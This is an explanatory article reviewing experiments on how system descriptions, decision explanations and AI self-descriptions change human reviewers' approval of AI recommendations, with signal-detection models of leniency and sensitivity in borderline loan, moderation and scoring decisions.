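# How explanations of an AI system's method sway human approval of borderline decisions

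## What reviewers are told and what they decide

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or interview a job applicant, and have a human reviewer who can accept or reject each recommendation. A decision takes effect only with the reviewer's recorded approval, called a sign-off. A decision against the recommendation is called an override. Researchers and policymakers have often urged human review in high-stakes fields, and some laws require it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this arrangement assumes people can correct the system's failures when they occur.

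A recommendation often comes with text about what the system is or why it produced this result. That text may influence the reviewer whether or not the recommendation is sound. Researchers, mostly in human–computer interaction, have tested this in many experiments, with conflicting results. In some, explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations, in others they made no difference, and in a few people decided better with them. The worry is greatest for borderline decisions, those close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, because competent reviewers may differ on them and a slight influence could determine the outcome.

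### Three kinds of account

Take a loan officer at a bank. An AI system has processed an application and recommends refusal, and the officer must confirm the refusal or reject it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper on a toolkit of explanation methods, used the same figure in 2019: the loan officer typically makes the final decision, and wants to know why the model recommends what it does. (Approval here always means approval of the recommendation. An officer who confirms a refusal has approved it, although the applicant gets no loan.)

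The application and the recommendation now stay the same, and only the text beside them changes. In the barest version, the officer sees only the word "refuse".

Another version adds a system description, a general account of what the system is, who built it, what data it learned from or how it works. For the lending model that Cau and Spano (2025) built in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, the officer might read that the system is a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) that learned from several hundred past loan requests and got about 83% of a separate test set right. The description would be the same for every applicant.

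The officer might instead get a decision explanation, which gives reasons for this one refusal. Cau and Spano tried four styles. The first showed the three most similar past applications and what the model predicted for them. The second was a bar chart of how far each fact about the applicant had pushed the model towards or away from refusal. The third gave an if-then rule that covered the case. The fourth, a counterfactual explanation, listed changes to the application that would have led to acceptance.

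The remaining version is a self-description, an AI system's own account of its reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge factual claims and explain, in two or three numbered paragraphs, which parts of the evidence most affected its verdict. For one of their two kinds of text, they only prompted the model to justify the verdict from the evidence. Such a prompt does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the verdict.

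A system description is the same for every applicant, so it cannot help the officer pick out a wrong refusal unless it mentions the kind of case the system handles badly. Decision explanations and self-descriptions change with the case, so they can expose an error, such as a refusal based on a misread income, but they can also make an error look reasonable.

### Trust, approval and decision quality

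Any of these texts might change how much the officer says they trust the system, whether they approve this refusal, or how good the resulting decision is. A text can change one of these without changing the others. Trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Approval is a behaviour, which most of the literature calls reliance. Decision quality depends on whether the recommendation was right, which the officer may never learn.

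A reviewer can accept a right output, override a wrong one, accept a wrong one (a false acceptance) or override a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues instead define the terms by overall rates, so a reviewer over-relies by accepting a larger share of outputs than the share that is right. If a system is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who approves 70% of its outputs is neither over- nor under-relying by this overall measure, even if the approvals include every wrong output. The case-by-case definition is the one that matters for sign-off, because sign-off is meant to stop particular bad decisions.

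The table applies this to 100 cases, of which the system gets 70 right. The arithmetic follows Schoeffer and colleagues. The reviewer without an account approves a random half of the outputs. In the other rows, an account has raised approvals to 70.

| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, overridden | Right, overridden | Approvals | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
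| No account, approves half at random | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Account, catches every error | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Account, cannot tell right from wrong | 49 | 21 | 9 | 21 | 70 | 58 |
| Account, catches no error | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

So the same rise in approvals is compatible with perfect review and with review that does harm. A reviewer who cannot tell the system's right decisions from its wrong ones has learned nothing useful from the account, but still gets eight more decisions right than before because the system is right more often than not. Approving everything unread would bring the number of correct decisions to 70.

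A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that an explanation improved anyone's judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical explanations of a system's advice, each of which raises correct decisions from 50 to 60 in 100. With the first, approvals of its recommendations fall to 30, all of them correct. With the second, approvals rise to 90 and include all 30 of the system's errors. A 2022 lending pilot, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, offers tentative evidence from real participants. Those who saw predicted outcomes as the explanation seemed less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, yet their decisions were about as good as other participants'. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the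 person is more accurate.

Questionnaires don't get round these problems, because stated trust is a poor guide to what people do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from photographs whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content, with help from a simulated AI. People who saw explanations answered 74% of questions correctly, against 68% for people who saw only recommendations. Sixty-five participants saw two styles of explanation, and they trusted a list of recognised ingredients more than a set of similar plates, rating them 3.68 and 3.44 out of 5. But when the AI was wrong, they did worse with the ingredient list, answering correctly 48% of the time against 63% with the similar plates.

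Later work also found that the link is weak. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of .25 between questionnaire trust and the rate at which people accepted the AI's suggestions, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject higher also reported more trust, but they did not accept more suggestions. Warren and colleagues report a stronger correlation, .425, across all their participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. Because participants were randomly assigned and the groups hardly differed, those figures are very hard to reconcile, and one of the signs is probably a mistake.

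People also have reasons to rely on a system they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. A loan officer with a long queue has a similar practical reason to rely on a system they distrust.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Brühlmann and co-authors, 2024) tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that the answers split into trust and distrust instead of fitting the single scale its designers had proposed. All of this limits what we can conclude from *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That correlation concerns attitudes and does not establish what the loan officer will approve.

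### Holding the output constant

The two questions are whether an explanation of the system's method changes reviewers' approval when the output stays the same, and whether it does so equally for right and wrong outputs.

If an account raises approval of right and wrong outputs alike, it has changed the reviewer's leniency, the overall readiness to approve whatever the quality of the output. If it widens the gap between them, it has improved sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones. The effect on accuracy follows from the two changes. Where *p* is the share of outputs that are right,

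change in accuracy = *p* × (change in approval of right outputs) − (1 − *p*) × (change in approval of wrong outputs).

If a system is right 90% of the time, a text that raises approval of both correct and incorrect outputs by ten percentage points improves reviewers' accuracy by eight points, even though it makes every wrong output more likely to be approved. Text that only makes reviewers more lenient raises accuracy more when the system is right more often.

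To answer both halves, an experimenter needs to show everyone the same outputs, include known errors, and randomly assign the account each person receives. Spillner and colleagues ran such an experiment. They took 15 records of university students from a dataset that includes who later graduated and who dropped out, and fixed the AI's predictions in advance so that four were wrong. The 298 people who completed the study imagined working in a student support office and judged the same 15 students. Some, chosen at random, also saw a decision explanation, which highlighted in green or red the three facts that best fitted the prediction. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted the predictions overall, or on how often they accepted the wrong ones.

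Each part of the design removes a different ambiguity in the result. At a real bank, the officers who open an explanation may be the ones who already doubt the recommendation, so the study assigns explanations at random. When a bank adopts a more explainable model, the recommendations usually change too, and either change could affect approvals, so the study keeps the recommendations the same. It also includes known errors to distinguish good approvals from bad ones.

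Studies also need to control what feedback participants get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the true answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the language model had been, though reliance started high, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment. Spillner and colleagues didn't tell participants how they had done until the end. Withholding feedback is also closer to lending, where an officer who confirms a refusal never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

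Researchers disagree about whether study participants should judge each case once, with the AI's advice, or twice, before and after seeing it. In the loan task of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each application alone and then again with the advice, which makes any change of mind visible. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a similar sequence. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Spillner and colleagues ran both versions and found more over-reliance when people had committed to an answer first. Findings from two-step studies may therefore not apply to an officer who opens a file and finds "refuse" already on it.

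In another experiment with fixed outputs, Warren and colleagues randomly assigned 208 people to see one of two kinds of model-written explanation or a plain restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Participants who saw the restatement used 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, compared with 76% and 39% for those who saw explanations of the verdict. Both rates rose by a similar amount, as they would if the text had made people slightly more lenient, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated the explanations as more helpful than the restatement. The task differed from a sign-off because the alternative to using the verdict was to do more research, which is a milder step than overriding it.

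In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some unaided and some with AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who got a recommendation with an explanation needed less evidence to say yes than unaided people did, while accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. The study used signal detection theory, which treats a decision as evidence compared with a threshold. The threshold fell by 0.34 with the explanation and by 0.19 with a recommendation alone. This is good evidence that leniency can change without a change in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the comparison was with people who had no AI and the explanation also included cues about uncertainty. The threshold also reflected readiness to say that the theme was present, which differs from readiness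 to accept the AI's output.

Cau and Spano used the loan officer's own task. They divided 288 people among six versions of a lending screen: no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with each of the four styles of explanation. Everyone judged the same eight applications. The system was wrong on three, recommending refusing one applicant who should have had the loan and accepting two who should not. Explanations that ranked the applicant's attributes did not significantly improve accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, counterfactual explanations widened the gap between approval of right outputs and approval of wrong ones, a sign of increased sensitivity. A high confidence score beside the recommendation had a much clearer effect, more than tripling the odds that people would follow it.

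These participants were members of the public with almost no lending experience. This is typical, as participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. The AI also makes errors more often in experiments than in real use. Cau and Spano told participants that the model was about 83% accurate, then gave them cases on which it was right 62.5% of the time so that there would be enough errors to study.

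Experiments that rely on known errors also need a correct answer for each case, and a borderline case on which competent reviewers differ may not have one. Using recorded outcomes only partly solves this, since a student can drop out for reasons that no reviewer could have read from the file. Cau and Spano chose half their applications from those on which the model had low confidence, a rough proxy for being borderline. They found no significant evidence that explanations affected approval differently for these applications, but with eight applications per person and a sample size planned around simpler comparisons, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

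## What makes a decision borderline, and why small influences matter most there

A decision can be borderline because the case falls near a fixed cut-off, because the facts are uncertain, or because people disagree about the standard.

### Cut-offs, uncertain facts and disputed standards

Suppose a bank refuses any loan whose repayments would take more than 40% of the applicant's income. One applicant earns a salary plus irregular overtime. The repayments come to 39.6% of income if the officer averages the overtime over a year, and 40.3% over six months. All the payslips are in the file and nobody disputes the rule, yet the choice of averaging period determines the outcome. If the bank's rulebook specifies the yearly average, a refusal is wrong, however close the case was.

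Uncertain facts cause a different kind of trouble. One claim in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever producing the energy spent on building it. The language model judged this false, with a certainty of only 31%. One of the two evidence documents traced the claim to a garbled quotation. The original had said that a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reviewer knows what "false" means here but doesn't know where the windmill stands. (The word "could" is also open to argument, so even this example is partly about meaning.)

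Some decisions would stay borderline even if the reviewer had more facts. For example, an employee might refuse to help a colleague who has repeatedly behaved selfishly. Researchers who study cooperation call this justified defection, and in theory cooperation is only stable if people regard it as good. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), people who were given everyday scenarios of this kind rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. If an AI system rated the employee's conduct for an appraisal, one competent reviewer might approve a rating of "good" and another a rating of "bad". An experimenter can measure how readily reviewers approve such ratings, but not how well they tell right ratings from wrong ones.

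Experiments seldom separate these situations. Several use the AI system's stated confidence to measure how close a decision is, although the two can differ. In Cau and Spano's loan task, two of the three wrong recommendations came with high confidence, which ranged from 68 to 85 out of 100. A loan officer might well have found those two applications doubtful.

### A reviewer with a cut-off

Let *q* stand for the quality of an output, meaning how well the facts of the case support the AI system's recommendation. The reviewer never sees *q* directly. What they perceive is *q* plus some random error, which has a spread (standard deviation) of *s*, and they approve if the result is above their personal cut-off *c*. The chance of approval is then

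P(approve) = Φ((*q* − *c*)/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. When *q* equals *c*, the error is as likely to push the reviewer's impression up as down, so the chance is 50%.

Now set *s* to 1 and add an explanation that lowers *c* by 0.3, whatever the case.

| Quality relative to the original cut-off | Approval before | Approval after | Change in percentage points |
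|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 2.3% | 4.5% | +2.2 |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 24.2% | +8.3 |
| On the line | 50.0% | 61.8% | +11.8 |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 90.3% | +6.2 |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 98.9% | +1.2 |

The explanation changes a decision only when the reviewer's impression falls between the old cut-off and the new one. That happens in about 12 of every 100 reviews of an output at the old cut-off, and in about 1 of every 100 reviews of an output two units above it.

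These effects are per case, so the total depends on how many cases of each kind there are. Suppose a bank has 1,000 recommendations to review, with 100 on the line and 900 two units above it. The explanation adds about 12 approvals among the 100 and 11 among the 900, so a tenth of the cases accounts for about half of the extra approvals. If only 20 were on the line and the other 980 were two units above it, most of the extra approvals would come from the clear cases.

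The effect also depends on the reviewer's precision. If *s* is 0.5, the same explanation raises approval on the line from 50% to 73% and has practically no effect two units away. If *s* is 2, approval on the line rises only to 56%, but approval two units above it rises by 3.4 percentage points. So an imprecise reviewer has a wider borderline region, but each case in the middle of it moves less. A reviewer's *s* can also change with working conditions and training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in attention or training among the things that stop people from noticing relevant cues.

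### Measuring sensitivity and leniency

The same model gives a way to put numbers on the two changes that an explanation might cause. It comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who oversee AI. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a reviewer approves and *F* the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Write *z* for the reverse of Φ, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(97.7%) is about 2. Then

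sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer who approves right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d*′ of 0. The criterion is the cut-off from the model, now measured in units of *s* from the midpoint between the average right output and the average wrong one. A reviewer with a lower criterion is more lenient.

In Warren and colleagues' group averages, *H* was 72.8% and *F* was 35.5% with only a restatement of the verdict, which gives a *d*′ of 0.98 and a criterion of −0.12. With an explanation of the verdict, the rates were 76.1% and 39.5%, which gives the same *d*′ but a criterion of −0.22. So the small difference between the groups, if it is real, comes entirely from greater leniency in the group that received explanations.

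The shift of 0.3 in the table may be too large. Benk and Miller measured a 0.34 drop in the criterion, but a bare recommendation accounts for 0.19 of it. The remaining 0.15, due to the explanation and its accompanying uncertainty cues, is enough to raise approval of a case exactly on the line from 50% to 56%. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but the same criterion, so Benk and Miller conclude that expertise doesn't protect against the shift. Because all the participants were lay people, the experiment can't show that this holds for professional reviewers.

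Papers differ in what they count as hits and false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, counts a corrected error as a hit and an altered true statement as a false alarm. This leaves sensitivity the same but flips the sign of the criterion, so a lenient reviewer has a high criterion in that paper. The paper also addresses perfect scores. If someone catches all three errors in a test, the hit rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. The usual remedy adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns three out of three into 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few errors per person, sensitivity is still a rough estimate.

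Leniency is not a fault in itself. The same paper gives the best place for the cut-off. A reviewer should override when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β\* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes when the output is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

and the stakes are the difference in value between handling that output well and handling it badly. For a system that is right 90% of the time, with equal stakes, β\* is 9, so the reviewer should let a good deal of mild doubt pass. If the stakes are nine times higher when the output is wrong, β\* falls to 1. On this view, over-reliance means a criterion too lenient for the stakes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) adds that a person can do better by using a different criterion depending on what the system's output is. An explanation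 that makes an overly strict reviewer more lenient could therefore do some good.

If the cut-off is in the right place, approving and overriding are about equally good for a case that sits on it, so a nudge that changes that one decision does little harm on average. The harm grows if the cut-off was already too lenient, or if the same text pushes thousands of decisions the same way. But where a rule fixes the line, being close to it doesn't reduce the harm to the applicant. Someone entitled to a loan at 39.6% of income loses as much from a wrongful refusal as someone at 20%.

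### Why a larger effect at the line proves little

In the table, we assumed that the explanation lowered the cut-off equally for every case, and the largest change still came at the line. We should therefore expect a larger effect on borderline cases even if nothing is special about them.

Suppose an experiment finds that an explanation raises approval from 50% to 62% for borderline cases and from 90% to 95% for clear ones. In percentage points, approval rose more than twice as much for the borderline cases. In the units of the model, it rose by 0.31 for the borderline cases and 0.36 for the clear ones, so the explanation had slightly more influence on the clear cases. To show that an explanation influences borderline cases more, an experimenter needs to find an interaction on the underlying scale, meaning that the explanation lowers the cut-off further for borderline cases than for clear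 ones. Logistic regression, unlike a comparison of raw percentages, tests for this on a similar scale, the logarithm of the odds.

Such an interaction is plausible because unsure reviewers may lean more on the AI. A reviewer might average their own reading of the case, which has spread *s*, with the AI's reading, which they believe has spread *t*. If they weight each reading by its reliability, the AI's share of the final judgement is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²). That share is 50% when the two spreads are equal and 80% when *s* is twice *t*.

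But evidence that unsure people take more advice doesn't settle whether explanations sway them more. If an explanation makes the AI seem more reliable, so that *t* falls from 1 to 0.8, the AI's share rises from 50% to 61% for the reviewer with an *s* of 1. For the reviewer with an *s* of 2, it rises only from 80% to 86%, because that reviewer was mostly following the AI already.

### What people do when they are unsure

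The clearest evidence on advice comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. The students first answered each puzzle without the AI and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a language model's written reasoning or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the model's output.

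In the 206 trials where a student's first answer conflicted with the AI's, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Students switched 82% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 36% at the highest. They made these choices before seeing any explanation. The analysis was exploratory, and the experimenters did not vary the students' confidence, so another trait or the puzzles themselves might explain the link.

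After seeing the explanations, the students were more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy had risen from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed when the answer appeared, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanations worked differently for right and wrong answers, though with 27 people they could have missed a sizeable difference. They also found no evidence that the link between confidence and reliance depended on whether the explanation was written reasoning or a heatmap. This comparison doesn't show whether unsure people respond more to having an explanation at all.

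*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) addresses that question more directly, because participants worked both with and without explanations. People who were less confident in their decisions accepted more of the AI's advice in both versions, and there was no reliable evidence that explanations changed this pattern. Participants looked at the explanations and said they valued them, but did not accept more advice because of them.

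Ambiguity can also make people more wary of AI. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) had nearly 400 people use a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food, which the participants thought they were testing before its launch. Over two days, they saw a harassing comment between two other users, both of them bots, and a notice that it had been moderated. The researchers varied whether the comment was clearly or ambiguously harassing, and whether the site attributed the moderation to other users, to an AI or to nobody in particular.

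When the comment was ambiguous, people trusted the decision less and saw the system as less accountable if the moderator was an AI. According to Cornell University's press release on Newswise, these doubts appeared only for ambiguous comments, but the paper's abstract uses the weaker word "especially". Ratings of fairness and objectivity did not differ, and neither did people's confidence that they understood the process.

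This fits poorly with the idea that people turn to the AI when in doubt, but the participants were bystanders who rated a moderator's decision rather than approving one themselves. The only information about the moderator that varied was its identity, which is a very limited description of the system. People also don't always distrust AI moderators. In *When AI moderates online content*, an experiment on hate speech and suicidal posts, 676 people trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation.

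The direction is even harder to predict when the standard itself is in dispute. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, returned to the employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Participants first rated the refusal, mostly close to neutral, and then saw a manager judge it good or bad. Whether the manager was human or an AI made no significant difference to how far they accepted the judgement.

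In a follow-up, participants saw an AI manager and a human manager disagree about the refusal. They preferred the AI's view only when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad. When the verdicts were swapped, they had no preference. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* suggests that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI seems to be applying a rule, but the study did not measure what participants inferred. Neither experiment included an explanation, so the results concern only who delivers a judgement in a borderline case.

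### Experiments that vary the explanation and the case

Very few experiments vary both the explanation and the difficulty of the case, and their results conflict. The strongest evidence that the two interact comes from *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues. They asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to buy or sell four stocks, and showed them an AI's forecast of the price a week ahead. The AI's confidence was either high or low, and the forecast came with either no explanation or one of three styles of explanation.

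Cau and colleagues ran their regression on the log-odds scale, where an interaction can be meaningfully interpreted. When the AI's confidence was low, an explanation based on the most influential indicators multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong forecast by about 1.8 and the odds of agreeing with a right one by about 0.6. When its confidence was high, the multipliers were about 0.4 and 1.3. The explanations therefore helped people tell right forecasts from wrong ones when the AI was confident, but made this harder when it wasn't. The individual multipliers are imprecise, but the overall pattern was statistically significant (p = .007), and explanations in the form of rules produced a similar pattern. The researchers recommend leaving explanations out when the AI's confidence is low.

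That would be a serious finding for borderline decisions if it held up, but each person made only four trades, and accuracy was close to a coin toss even in the best groups. Cau and colleagues also note that low confidence may produce weaker explanations, so the explanations may have changed along with the cases. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), a second paper by the same team that year, again studied AI uncertainty and explanation style together. Cau and Spano later summarised both papers as showing that the AI's confidence influences how well each style works, but their own larger loan experiment in 2025 found no significant interaction between confidence and style.

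Warren and colleagues also tested whether the effect of an explanation depended on the model's certainty. When certainty was below 50%, people used 43.8% of the model's verdicts without an explanation and 50.0% with an explanation of the verdict. When certainty was above 50%, the figures were 64.5% and 65.6%. The increase was larger when certainty was low, as expected if explanations matter more in borderline cases, and it would still be larger on the underlying scale, but the interaction was far from significant.

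Other studies vary how difficult a decision is rather than how close it is to the line. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), gave people easy, medium and hard mazes along with an AI's choice of exit. The explanation either highlighted the AI's path on the maze or spelled it out in words ("left, left, up"). Their theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of following a wrong answer, so an explanation that makes checking easy should reduce over-reliance. Their five studies supported this. But an exit is right or wrong however large the maze, so in the terms of the model, a harder maze increases *s* without bringing the answer nearer to the line.

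In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a study of 274 people, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found that none of the explanations they tested improved reliance compared with advice alone. People accepted wrong advice more often when the explanations included examples, though this varied with the complexity of the task and people's own performance. Two more partial tests come from the unusual apartments in a set of house-price experiments and the harder posts in BiasX, a content-moderation study.

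None of these experiments placed cases at measured distances from an agreed line and then varied the explanation. An experimenter could do this by having a separate group judge every case without explanations, using their approval rates to locate each case, and then testing whether an explanation shifts the cut-off by the same amount throughout. Clear cases make this difficult because they require many more decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 units at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 270 independent decisions per group for cases on the line, but about 1,800 for cases two units above it, where nearly everyone already approves. Comparing the two shifts takes even more data, which is a good reason to treat the null results from small experiments as inconclusive.

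## Descriptions of the system when its outputs stay the same

System descriptions are the easiest kind of explanation to test, because an experimenter can change the description while keeping the outputs the same. They should also matter least to any single decision. For example, who built a lending model is relevant to a loan application only as a clue to how often the model is right.

### One set of scores, two descriptions

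The most direct test is in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025). Forty-two students from computer science courses sat a practice job interview by video call, with a researcher playing the recruiter. Between 2 and 12 days later, each student logged on to a website that showed excerpts from the interview with scores from 0 to 100 for conciseness and verbal anxiety, followed by advice on how to answer better. The students thought an AI model had produced all this, but three trained coders had worked out the scores by hand. For conciseness, the coders divided the number of relevant words in an answer by the total. For anxiety, they counted things like filler words, long pauses and unfinished sentences.

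Before seeing any scores, half the students read that a graduate student had built the model, using a decision tree and 150 interview transcripts from the university. The other half read that it came from Meta and was a deep neural network trained on 63 million English news articles and then on just over 100 interview transcripts. A separate line gave the model's complexity as "Basic" or "Advanced". Students had to pass a quiz on the description before the website let them continue.

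The students scored six of their own answers before they read the description. They then scored twelve, including the same six, with the system's scores in view. Chu and colleagues could therefore check how close each student's final scores were to the system's and whether the student had changed the earlier ones. All six comparisons favoured the "Advanced" group, though not all were significant.

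| What Chu and colleagues compared | *p* |
|---|---|
| Movement of students' scores towards the system's | .004 |
| Closeness of students' scores to the system's | .007 |
| Stated agreement with the advice | .031 |
| Willingness to apply the advice | .044 |
| Willingness to use the system in future | .061 |
| Trust in the system | .269 |

The first result is large. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read about Meta's network would have moved further towards the system about three times in four. (The measure seems to count only scores that started at least five points away and then moved closer, so it reflects how far students went when they moved, and not how many stayed put.)

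However, each group had only 21 students, and Chu and colleagues did not correct for running six tests. The simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .0083, which the first two results meet but the next two don't. The first two results also overlap, because both depend on the scores students gave when they could see the system's scores. With groups this small, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the effects that reached significance are probably smaller than they appear.

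For the same reason, the result for trust means little. Chu and colleagues suggest that the description affected reliance but not trust because the two are distinct. They may be right, but trust leaned in the same direction as the other measures, and 42 people are too few to show that a description changes reliance without changing trust.

It is also unclear which part of the description affected agreement, because the developer, the type of model, the source and amount of data, and the "Basic" or "Advanced" label all changed together. A computer science student would know what a neural network is, but anyone can see that "Advanced" is meant to be better than "Basic". The graduate student's model was hardly at a disadvantage on interview transcripts, the data closest to the task. And because every student read one of the two descriptions, we can't tell whether the "Advanced" description raised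 agreement or the "Basic" one lowered it.

Both groups received the same outputs, with different descriptions of the model behind them. Neither model existed, so any difference between the groups came from what they had read. This makes it a placebo description of a system, which differs from a placebo explanation, an empty reason given for one decision. The experiment is evidence that a description can make people agree more with the same outputs, but it included no known errors, so it doesn't show whether they would have agreed more with wrong ones. The students were also scoring their own interviews, with no one else's job at stake.

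### Showing people the formula

Neither of those descriptions gave the students a way to check a score. A fuller, truthful description might, for example by revealing a model's formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tried this in four online experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In one experiment, participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some people saw those amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but the researchers built the two versions so that their rounded predictions matched for all but one apartment. A visible formula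 counts as a system description because it is the same for every apartment, although people can also use it to work out why a particular apartment got its predicted price.

The two-fact formula helped people understand the model, in that they became much better at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their own estimates were worse than the model's on average, so they would have done well to follow it.

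The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Participants who had the model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model, and those who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. This happened in the first experiment (p = .003) and again in the second, which divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to the US average. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction, but those who saw the formula ended up further from the actual selling price.

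This result is odd because only the people who corrected the error less were shown its cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations. One was that the numbers in the formula distracted participants from the apartment's strange layout. The other was anchoring. Participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it, and those who knew the formula guessed high, which may have raised their final estimates.

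The last two experiments give more support to the first explanation. In the third, people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they heard about any model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected errors. The fourth removed the anchor by dropping the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, but seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting errors. Some participants in that experiment also saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and among them the formula no longer had a significant effect (p = .996 for one apartment and .10 for another, even more unusual one). A general warning may have some of the same effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of those who had heard that the AI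 could err reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others.

In the cut-off model, the formula's effect looks more like a rise in *s*, the spread of the error in a reviewer's impression, than like greater leniency. Greater leniency would also have brought people closer to the predictions on ordinary apartments, but in the first two experiments the people who saw the eight-fact formula strayed furthest from those predictions. Doubling *s* from 1 to 2 leaves approval of a case on the line at 50%, but raises approval of an output two units below the line from 2% to 16%. A description that distracts reviewers should therefore do most of its harm among clear errors, while one that impresses them should have its largest effect near the line.

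That is an inference from the model, since the participants gave prices and did not approve or reject anything. They were also lay people working with a single regression. But the results for the overpriced apartments show that a description can affect decisions that are far from borderline.

### A name for the source

A reviewer at work may not know a system's formula or much else about it. Often the only description is a word or two, such as "AI score" at the top of a column.

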